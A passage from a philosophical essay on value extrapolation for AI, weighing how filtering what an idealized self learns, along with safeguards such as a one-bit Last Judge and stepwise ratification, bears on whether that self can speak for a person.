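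The essay's other safeguards apply to the extrapolation's conclusions. An extrapolated want would count for less as its distance grew, meaning as it became harder to explain to the actual self. It would also count for less if it was unpredictable or contradicted the person's other wants. If unpredictability and contradiction became too great, the AI would call a programmer or shut down.

Distance would weaken commands much faster than vetoes. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The essay gives no formula, but suppose each unit of distance cuts a command's remaining force by half and a veto's by a tenth. At a distance of five units, a command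 would keep about 3 percent of its force and a veto about 59 percent.

This asymmetry makes sense because a veto usually leaves many options open, while a command may leave only one. If the distant selves are wrong about cheesecake, obeying their veto does little harm. But being hard to explain is a poor sign that a want is corrupt. Carlsmith imagines a vastly more intelligent version of himself whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. This version cannot explain the appeal, but insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Giving less weight to distant selves favors the puppies, whether this version has gone mad or discovered something wonderful.

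Yudkowsky had doubts about these rules before he finished the essay, because if every change required wide agreement, people might never replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He decided to leave the rules for extrapolated people to choose later, if they wanted them, and to include them in the starting design only if they would not get in the way of such improvements.

### What could a judge do with one bit?

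Yudkowsky suggested another safeguard, which would operate after the extrapolation but before the AI acted on it. The programmers might appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the outcome and return a single bit, 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop. The judge would be allowed to stop the outcome but not to adjust it, and one bit is too little to carry instructions.

If the judge said no, the programmers could try another way of extrapolating, but Yudkowsky would allow them only about three tries. Choosing among three outcomes would give them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3), and choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits. Repeated tries also weaken the check. If every version of the procedure were corrupt and the judge missed the corruption 5 percent of the time, the chance that at least one version would pass is 14 percent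 after three tries and 56 percent after sixteen. Arbital warns that if a project needed a dozen tries, the version that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

A judge might also stop an improvement. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 looking at America in 2000. Even most abolitionists, though glad that slavery was gone, would recoil from interracial marriage. Suppose 80 percent of the outcomes that reach a judge are improvements and 20 percent are corrupt. The judge stops 95 percent of the corrupt ones but also, out of shock, 60 percent of the improvements. Only 3 percent of the outcomes that pass will be corrupt, but 72 percent of those the judge stops would have been improvements. Yudkowsky left the question of whether CEV needed a Last Judge to a future theory of how to verify such an AI.

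Arbital suggests keeping the judge's reasons from the programmers, so that they aren't tempted to adjust the procedure until they like the result. A volunteer judge might inspect the outcome in a room full of explosives that go off if the judge answers no. The programmers would then learn only that the answer was no, but the judge would have a strong incentive to say yes.

The same page describes a vote by extrapolated versions of the people who contributed to building the AI. They could accept or reject the extrapolation of humanity but not amend it. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate humanity again without the parts of people's decision-making that would, given the power, ignore everyone else's wishes and welfare. The contributors would then vote on the new result, and if they rejected that too, the AI would shut down.

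### Could the idealized self decide when it is ready?

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, leaves the filtering to the person undergoing the extrapolation. His summary, *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, describes taking an emulation of a human (a detailed computer model of the person's brain), placing it in a hypothetical environment with enormous computing power, and adopting whatever values it eventually settles on. Nobody outside withholds information, but the simulated person has no deadline and can put off a dangerous idea for as long as they like. Christiano offered this as, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not think it was an adequate way to control an AI.

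Christiano expected the simulated person to begin by creating a pleasant place to work and a community to work with, which might include copies of themselves. Commenters on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* replied that it might be far too hard for one person to organize a whole society while keeping their own values from drifting. They added that early choices about the environment could affect all the later ones, and that the person might create an attractive companion and then put off the real problem forever. Christiano acknowledged that someone who discovered they existed only hypothetically might also start to care more about hypothetical people.

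The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that human values may resemble a machine-learning system, which can work well on familiar inputs and behave erratically on unfamiliar ones. Dai would have an AI consult idealized people who live in safe, familiar surroundings and face strange situations only when they are ready. One objection is that sheltered people may misjudge what they have never experienced. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, for example, thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners until he volunteered to undergo it. Dai answers that idealized people could also choose to undergo it, once they had worked out how to do so safely.

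This lets people control the timing, but some would use it to avoid ever changing their minds. Dai also worries that, in the real world, someone sure of his values could tell his AI to block any message that might alter them.

### Can each version approve the next?

In reply to Carlsmith, Christiano later suggested that a person improve in small steps, with each version of the person approving the next step. A tired woman might decide to rest, and her rested self might then decide to spend a year studying history. Yudkowsky had described a similar process in 2004. The AI would ask how a person would define wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, then ask that wiser version for a better definition, and so on, keeping track of how far each version was from the original person.

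This kind of ratification relies on an earlier version of the person approving each step, not on the final self's approval. A woman deciding whether to rest, for example, still has her present values and can easily understand the change she is considering.

However, small steps can add up to a change she would never have approved all at once. Imagine a 100-point scale from complete altruism to complete egoism, and suppose each version of her accepts any change of up to one point. A hundred approvals could then turn an altruist into an egoist. Requiring every later version to stay within 20 points of the original would prevent this, but a similar limit might have kept a slave owner in 1750 from becoming an abolitionist.

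Mistakes also accumulate. If each approval has a 1 percent chance of letting a corruption through, the chance of at least one getting through in 100 steps is 63 percent, and the corrupted version then approves the later steps. We could have ten copies of the person think about each step for a thousand years, but Carlsmith finds that he can always ask for a hundred copies, or for more copies to check the first ones, and that he has no basis for deciding where to stop.

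Christiano thinks the method works best for the first few steps, which fix the most obvious problems, and that hard questions will remain about which idealizations are best. Even the early steps involve value judgments, because people have conflicting desires and each improvement may strengthen some and weaken others.

### Could copies take the risk?

Carlsmith also imagines sending out an explorer, a copy of himself that tries something dangerous while a crowd of other copies watches over it. A commenter on his essay proposed stricter rules, under which many explorers enter a locked room, pursue a risky line of thought and write down their conclusion. A supervising copy reads the conclusion only if every explorer passes a lie-detector test while stating that they met no dangerous idea.

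Sending several explorers makes a danger easier to notice. If an idea converts one person in ten, a single explorer has a 90 percent chance of coming out unchanged, but the chance that 20 explorers all do is only 12 percent. However, a single failure is enough to keep the conclusion from the supervisor, so this rule would usually suppress an idea that leaves nine people in ten unharmed.

The lie detector would catch an explorer who was trying to trick the supervisor, but not one who was sincerely mistaken. A convert to egoism, for example, would sincerely deny having met a dangerous idea. A better test would compare each explorer's values before and after exploring. This would reveal the conversion, but not whether the explorer had made a mistake or learned something.

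### What would each filter do with the egoist novel?

The novel that turns altruists into egoists is a good test of these proposals, because it contains no falsehoods and includes useful facts about charities. The table is for an idealized self that starts as an altruist and knows how the novel affects its readers.

| Safeguard | Who decides | What happens to the novel | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
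| Leaving out bad influences | The extrapolated people | They exclude it if they decide before reading it and include it if they decide afterward | Rejecting a good idea unheard |
| Discount for distance | The AI | Its conclusion loses little force, because egoism is easy to understand | Blocking insights that are hard to explain |
| Veto rule | Distant selves | The convert has little power to command selfishness but can stop a particular gift | Letting in a corruption that takes the form of a warning |
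| Last Judge | One person | The judge stops a selfish outcome, unless the novel converts the judge too | Stopping moral progress |
| Contributors' vote | Extrapolated builders of the AI | They reject a selfish outcome, unless they have read the novel too | Approving a corruption they share |
| Waiting until ready | The idealized self | It postpones the novel, perhaps forever | Never hearing a sound criticism |
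| Stepwise ratification | Each earlier version | It refuses the whole book but might accept one chapter at a time | Letting in a corruption in small steps |
| Exposure in copies | The unexposed copies | They can take the facts about charities and leave the egoism | Treating every change of values as damage |

The veto rule is weaker than it looks because people can often rephrase a command as a veto. Instead of telling the altruist "Keep your money," a convert could sincerely warn, "Stop! You will regret giving that away." Yudkowsky limits this problem by making a narrow range of futures easier to veto than a wide one. The convert could therefore block one donation more easily than all charity, but could still issue a new warning before each donation.

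Withholding the novel until the idealized self is ready leads to a different problem. If "ready" means calm, rested and well educated, the novel might still convert it to egoism. If "ready" means that the novel would no longer convert it, the filter depends on the assumption that conversion would be a mistake, and the idealized self could not learn from the novel that egoism was right.

Conversion would be especially serious in Christiano's procedure, where the simulated person's values become the AI's goal. A commenter on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* pointed out that if the simulated people became convinced egoism was right, they might have the AI serve them instead of the biological humans it was meant to help.

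Exposure in copies helps the altruist most. The explorers can read the novel and write down which charities do the most good, and the lie detector is useful because the converts might want to mislead her about the facts. This doesn't settle whether she should remain an altruist, and neither does asking a friend to read the novel for her.

Nearly every safeguard that would protect an altruist from a novel that would make him an egoist would also protect an egoist from one that would make him an altruist. The exception is the second round of Arbital's vote, which explicitly favors concern for others by leaving out the parts of people that would disregard everyone else. But the second round happens only if the contributors reject the first result, and contributors who had already become egoists might accept it.

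### Why does someone still have to read it?

The screening problem is that a screener usually has to understand an item to recognize that it is dangerous and block it. Content moderators, for example, protect other people from violent videos by watching the videos themselves. A filter on an extrapolation similarly moves the exposure from the idealized self to a screener without removing it.

Some methods would expose the screener to less of the information. The screener could read a summary, but someone would have to read the original to write it. The filter could exclude a category, such as everything that weakens concern for others, but someone would have to find out which items belong to it. It could also exclude everything by certain authors, which requires no reading but would block their good ideas along with the bad ones.

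Having a screener view dangerous information in place of the idealized self can still be worthwhile, particularly if the danger is trauma. The screener could watch film of a massacre and tell the idealized self how many people died and what might have saved them. If the screener is conscious, its nightmares are a real harm, but they do not distort the idealized self's judgment, and hardly anyone would mistake them for wisdom. However, the idealized self loses the vivid understanding that many theorists want it to have.

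Conversion is harder to screen for, because it can corrupt the screener's judgment without obvious damage. If the screener is a copy of the altruist, the novel will convert the copy too, and the copy may then report that the book is safe and worth reading. Using a fresh copy for each item would prevent small effects from building up, but it would not help with an item that converts people by itself. Arbital warns that anyone who looks at the internal workings of an extrapolation might come across something in the simulated future that hacks their mind. Limiting a judge to a one-bit answer prevents a corrupted judge from spreading the idea to the programmers, but the judge can still use that bit to approve it.

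The number of items a screener must check also matters. If a million unsound arguments would fool the idealized self, as in the earlier example, a screener that caught 99.9 percent of them would still let about 1,000 through.

### Would a screener with different weaknesses help?

Intuition and explicit reasoning already act as screeners of a kind, because each can check the other. A gut feeling may save someone from a grand theory that calls for killing a whole class of people. But Dai argues that gut feelings developed in a narrow range of situations and may be no use outside it. For example, if a computer game accidentally evolved creatures that seemed conscious, most people's intuitions would be a poor guide to whether turning the game off is acceptable. Intuition and reasoning can also fail together, as when a person wants to believe something and reasons toward it.

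A panel of different people might do better. Suppose each of three screeners misses 10 percent of corrupting items and wrongly blocks 10 percent of valuable ones, and their errors are independent. If any one screener can block an item, only 0.1 percent of corrupting items get through, but the panel also blocks 27 percent of valuable ones. If blocking takes two votes, both error rates fall to 2.8 percent.

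These figures hold only if the screeners' errors are independent. If 5 percent of corrupting items would fool every human, no human panel can stop more than 95 percent of them. Training in philosophy did not remove order effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, so choosing screeners with different training may not make their errors independent enough.

An AI could differ from people much more. One that cared only about paperclips could read the egoist novel any number of times without being tempted to change its goal. It could also warn the altruist that she would become an egoist, but she already knew that. She wants to know whether the change would be an improvement, and the AI would need a standard for judging changes in values to tell her. If its designers gave it her values, the novel might convert it too, or it might reject every argument for egoism, including any sound ones.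 If they gave it different values, she would need a reason to trust those values.

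## Who chooses the filter, and does filtering cost the idealized self its authority?

An altruist who lets an AI screen what her idealized self will read has to decide what values the AI should use. Anyone who designs a filter faces a similar choice. It creates a dilemma for theories on which things are good for a person because her idealized self wants them:

1. Things are good for a person only because her idealized self wants them for her.
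2. Some truths or arguments would corrupt or destabilize the idealized self, so the extrapolation needs a filter.
3. Different filters would produce idealized selves that want different things.
4. Something must make one filter the right one: her present attitudes, the attitudes of an idealized version of her, or a standard independent of both.
5. If her present attitudes do, she cannot be wrong about which filter to use, and where those attitudes conflict, no filter is right.
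6. If the attitudes of an idealized version do, we already need a filter to produce that version.
7. If an independent standard does, something besides her idealized self's wants helps determine what is good for her, which contradicts the first premise.
8. Therefore, the theory must put her present attitudes beyond criticism, go in a circle, or assume some of the values it was meant to explain.

Carlsmith raises these three problems for idealization in general, and choosing a filter is part of idealizing. Theorists could avoid the dilemma by denying that extrapolation needs a filter, but then they would have to accept that heroin is best for the father whose perfect forecast makes him want it above all else. They could also deny that different filters would lead to different wants, though nobody can test this yet.

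### Can a person's present attitudes settle it?

The altruist would probably want to keep the egoist novel out of her extrapolation. But she may also want to be someone who hears the other side. If so, her present attitudes support two different filters. We can't resolve the conflict by telling her to use the best way of resolving conflicts, just as a group that disagrees about how to vote can't settle that by voting in the best way.

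One could reply that a person's views about how to deliberate outrank her other desires. Carlsmith tests this idea with the example of Harriet, who wants her co-worker to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't. Most people would side with the wish. But Harriet has both attitudes, and Carlsmith asks why a desire should have more authority just because it is about another desire. In some cases it clearly shouldn't, such as when a soldier pities his prisoners but wishes he didn't because his officers have taught him that pity is weakness.

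Present attitudes about filters would also be impossible to criticize. Suppose a mother endorses a filter that excludes anything upsetting because she thinks calm people judge best. She then learns that the idealized self it produces would no longer care about her children. She could sensibly conclude that she had chosen a bad filter. But if her attitudes about filters determine which one is right, she has to conclude instead that her children don't matter. Carlsmith points out that people normally test a way of reflecting partly by what it would make them give up.

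Defenders of this option may hope that each person is already committed to a procedure for working out her values, and that the extrapolation only has to carry it out. Her uncertainty about her values would then be like uncertainty about the answer to a long sum she has not finished. But few people have such a procedure, and Carlsmith suspects that any choice they made about how to reflect might depend on the weather or what they had for breakfast.

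### Can the idealized self choose its own filter?

If the actual self might choose badly, asking which filter she would choose if she were uncorrupted is circular, because we need a filter to find out what an uncorrupted version of her would say. Yudkowsky's illustration is that you cannot find out what the made-up word "flongy" means by asking how you would define it if you were flongier.

We could instead accept any filter that the resulting self approves of. Carlsmith objects that self-approval is too easy to get. If someone brainwashed him into wanting only to make paperclips, he would probably regard the brainwashing as the moment he discovered what really matters. Likewise, the convert to egoism approves of having read the novel, and the altruist approves of having avoided it.

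Self-disapproval is better evidence than self-approval. If people regret what a procedure did to them, as many people addicted to heroin regret what the drug did to them, that is a reason to distrust the procedure. Testing for self-approval can therefore rule out some filters, but many would pass, and the test gives no basis for choosing among them.

Yudkowsky thinks we can escape the circle by starting with terms we already understand. For example, his stepwise search for a better definition of wisdom starts from "knew more" and "thought faster", which we can understand without defining wisdom, and continues until the answers stop changing. The starting procedure has to work well enough to answer hard questions, but not perfectly. A filter could begin by excluding only what almost nobody would defend, such as hypnotic spirals and exhaustion, and the resulting self could decide what else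 to exclude.

This gives a designer somewhere to start, but where the process stops may depend on where it started. Suppose each version of a person chooses what share of all possible arguments the next version will hear. Suppose also that hearing few arguments makes her more cautious and hearing many makes her more open, so that a version who has heard a share x chooses 3x² − 2x³ for the next. If the first version hears 40 percent, the next three hear about 35, 28 and 20 percent, and later versions eventually hear almost none. If the first hears 60 percent, the next three hear about 65, 72 and 80 percent, and later versions eventually hear almost all. Both sequences converge, and the final version in each approves of her own filter.

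Yudkowsky expected that different starting points might lead to different stable results. He would accept any of them, as long as people ended up in a "Nice Place to Live". But to judge whether a place is nice, we need a standard that does not come from the result we are judging.

### Why not rule out bad results directly?

A designer who was sure that egoism is wrong could write a filter against it. Yudkowsky considers a similar proposal, to extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred. He replies that the designer's view that compassion is better is itself a human judgment, and the extrapolation is supposed to include such judgments already, as part of people's wish to be better.

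He takes this position even though he thinks the results could be terrible. If only 20 percent of people turned out to care about fairness, the other 80 percent might agree to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. Yudkowsky calls this a real possibility, but says fixing the outcome in advance would make the procedure "a farce". He also distrusts his own judgment, and expects he would get at least three wrong if he listed ten inalienable rights.

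Yudkowsky asks designers to imagine that members of al-Qaeda are building the AI and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake, and to follow only the advice they would want those members to follow. We would be happy for al-Qaeda to exclude flattery and exhaustion, but not everything that might weaken their faith. This test counts against a filter that protects an altruist by excluding whatever would change her basic values, because the same filter would protect al-Qaeda's values.

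This is a good argument for someone who fears he may be badly wrong without knowing it. It has less force for someone who is certain of his values, since he may see nothing wrong with a rule that corrects his opponents' errors and leaves his values unchanged.

### Why should a subjectivist idealize at all?

The remaining option is to choose the filter by a standard independent of the person's attitudes. The obvious standard excludes information that makes the idealized self a worse judge of what is good for her, but this assumes that some things are good for her before the idealized self judges them. *Why idealize?* (Enoch 2005) raises the same difficulty for every kind of idealization. Subjectivists hold that a person's attitudes make things good for her, so Enoch asks why they don't use her actual attitudes.

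One defense of idealizing is that it gives more plausible results. Enoch replies that many theories could fit our intuitions, so a theory needs something else in its favor. Another defense, suggested by Lewis, is that people who are unsure whether something is good already idealize by trying to imagine it fully. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact to discover. He concedes that his objection does not apply to theorists who openly aim to revise the ordinary idea of value, as Brandt and Railton did.

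Sobel says that a person needs a perfect forecast of her options. He also rejects the suspicion that subjectivists rig the procedure to get the answers they like. He argues that someone who wanted to guarantee certain answers would be unlikely to choose a fully informed self, because it is hard to know what such a self would want. In his ice cream example, the designer can work out how to run a fair tasting without knowing which flavor will win.

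This reply works much better as a defense of full information than as a defense of a filter. Someone who withholds the novel because it turns readers into egoists has looked at the result and changed the procedure to avoid it, which is what Enoch suspected. Sobel's tasting suggests that a filter is less suspicious if its designer can justify it without knowing which values it will favor. Rest periods, varied order and a rule against flattery could all be justified this way.

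Sobel's answer also allows a designer to leave out truths irrelevant to what the options are like, and to prevent one experience from spoiling the next, as toothpaste can spoil the first taste of ice cream. But it doesn't allow anyone to withhold an accurate picture of heroin because it would make the father want the drug. Sobel says that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it cannot guarantee a perfect forecast. His alternative, Humean answer is stricter, because if the aim is for reason to influence desire as far as it can, every missing truth is a shortcoming.

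Some subjectivists require less than full information. Sobel notes that Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs. An altruist who has never read the novel may meet this condition, so it would permit a designer to leave out the novel, but also every argument for altruism.

Enoch's *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* renewed the challenge in reply to Sobel, on the ground that such theories still let only some of a person's responses count. The philosopher Dale Dorsey agrees that subjectivism requires idealizing, but thinks most subjectivists do it wrongly because they and their critics have overlooked how different its roles can be. For example, an idealization might work out what a person already values by removing contradictions among her attitudes, or it might give her experiences from which she could form new values. If only the first role is legitimate, we have a principled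 reason to leave out the novel, but we would also have to leave out the music that might have taught David to love a festival. The altruist's present attitudes would again be hard to criticize, except where they contradict one another.

Kauppinen's *Fittingness and Idealization* gives a different answer, drawing on David Hume and Adam Smith. People who act on their immediate reactions run into practical problems. Two neighbors, for instance, may each resent the other's smallest offense and overlook their own. To solve such problems, people learn to discount reactions formed in some circumstances and to trust those of an impartial, well-informed spectator. They can do this without assuming that the spectator detects facts about value that exist apart from anyone's reactions. Kauppinen adds that different problems call for different ideal judges, so the best judge of a painting may not be the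 best judge of a quarrel.

Of these answers, Kauppinen's gives the clearest reason to withhold some truths. If a book would make the spectator partial to himself, he could no longer settle quarrels, and this reason to keep it from him does not assume egoism is false. But it is less clear what problem the idealized self must solve when one woman is deciding how to live. An altruist wants a judge who will help her do good, while a convert wants one who will help him enjoy his money. We would have to choose between these problems before choosing a filter.

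### Can a filtered self still speak for the person?

Full information was supposed to ensure that no further fact could change what a person wants, and filtering removes that assurance. If an egoist tells the altruist that she would agree with him if she had read the novel, she knows he is right. She can reply that the novel would have corrupted her, but a man brought up to despise his neighbors could also say that their memoirs would corrupt him.

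Yet every finite mind misses something. Even without a deliberate filter, an extrapolation would have to leave out whatever the mind could not hold and present the rest in some order. Just 20 facts can be presented in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and because of path dependence, some of those orders might lead to different values. If missing one fact or one possible order were enough to destroy a person's authority, no one would have that authority.

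This shows that an omission need not be disqualifying, but the reason for it matters too. A historian who runs out of time to read some letters can still write a trustworthy book. If she leaves them unread because she expects them to refute her, we would trust the book less, even though she has read the same material in both cases.

An American judge may keep relevant evidence, such as a gruesome photograph, from a jury if its tendency to inflame them substantially outweighs its value as proof. We don't usually think the verdict loses authority as a result. But the judge can tell prejudice from proof because the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, whatever the jury decides. On a theory where the idealized self's verdict makes something good, the designer of a filter has no fact independent of the verdict to rely on.

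The best argument for filtering is that a self wrecked by information has no authority either. If knowing every massacre would leave the idealized self unable to think, we lose little by giving it a written summary. People with very different values could accept this filter, since an altruist and an egoist both need an idealized self that works. It is much harder to find a filter against conversion that both would accept. (Some cases are hard to classify, such as the self that stops valuing anything and has no regrets.)

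A filtered self could also have authority on some questions but not others. An altruist who has not read the novel is still a good guide to which charity saves the most lives, because the case for egoism is irrelevant to that. She is a much weaker guide to whether she should remain an altruist, which is the kind of question an ambitious extrapolation was supposed to answer.

### What if several filters agree?

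We would not have to choose among filters if they all led to the same wants. Carlsmith thinks those wants might overlap a good deal. Hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him almost whichever of them we consulted. Suppose we extrapolate the altruist three times, once without the novel, once with a dry summary of it and once with the whole book. All three selves might agree that she should not burn her money and that one charity does more good than another, even if they disagree about whether she should give.

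Where they disagree, there may be no fact about what is best for her. Carlsmith suggests that we could tolerate this, since many useful concepts are vague. Some people are clearly bald, for example, even though nobody can say how many hairs a bald man may have. Such vagueness seems acceptable when the question is how much she should value cheesecake, but it is harder to accept when the question is whether she should care about anyone else.

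How much agreement we find also depends on which filters we include. If nine out of ten of them leave out the novel, most of the resulting selves will favor altruism. Yudkowsky proposes that such a search try only a few procedures, look for agreement rather than any particular answer, and stop at the first procedure that works well enough. For instance, it might vary how far it extrapolates people and try two orders for the steps. If neither order produced agreement, the search should end with the conclusion that humanity does not want anything in the relevant sense. These limits would leave a designer less room to get the answer he likes, but someone would still have to decide which procedures were plausible enough to try.

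### Does the person have to decide in the end?

Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical version of a person can relieve her of the decision. He imagines someone who believes she should do whatever she would do if she had full information, and who then gets full information. By her own standard, she should now do whatever she would do in her present situation. But she would try to do what she should, so this gives her no answer. At some point she has to choose without consulting a more ideal version of herself.

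Yudkowsky makes a similar point about humanity. He thinks people should work out their own philosophies, because if they only asked their extrapolated selves, those selves might not know any other way to find an answer either. He also denies that CEV would have any moral authority, and he would not feel obliged to change his mind if he disagreed with it. Arbital's account gives extrapolation much more authority, because it defines what is right for a person as the result of extrapolating that person.

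A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his idealized self might be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow such a self, even if every procedure led to it. On this view, the altruist doesn't have to prove that her filter is correct before she declines to read the novel. She can treat the converts as advisors, listen to what they say about charities, and decide for herself what kind of person to be.

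This is an appealing picture of how someone might use an idealized self in her own life, but Carlsmith admits that he has not explained how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary. If her choice creates the standard, it is hard to see what besides factual mistakes would make the choice a bad one. The picture is also less helpful to someone who must design an extrapolation for other people. The designer has to choose a starting procedure before they can decide anything through it, and Yudkowsky accepts that this choice could greatly affect where they end up.

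### How does a moral realist escape?

A realist can reject the first premise, since realists think that some things are good whatever anyone wants. Enoch defends one such view in *Taking Morality Seriously*, arguing that there are truths about what we should do beyond the facts of nature. For a realist, the idealized self can be like Enoch's watch, and filtering what it learns is no more suspicious than keeping a watch dry. Whether the novel misled the altruist or taught her something depends on whether egoism is true, and neither her approval nor the convert's makes it true.

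Agreement between filters also means more to a realist than to a subjectivist. Suppose three idealized selves, produced with different filters, each have an 80 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. If all three agree, the probability that they are right is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 98 percent. For a subjectivist, their agreement only removes the need to choose among them, and is not evidence of any further fact.

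However, the realist must still find out which filters make the idealized self more accurate. As Street argued, people can check value judgments only against other value judgments. In practice, the realist would therefore have to choose a filter by consulting the same present or idealized attitudes as everyone else. She avoids the circle because she treats these attitudes as fallible evidence about which filter is right, not as what makes it right. For example, the mother whose filter would stop her caring about her children could count that result against the filter.

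This works only if the idealized selves' judgments are reliable enough to count as evidence, and Street argues that for a realist they are not. If each of the three selves were right only half the time, their agreement would leave the probability that they are right at 50 percent.
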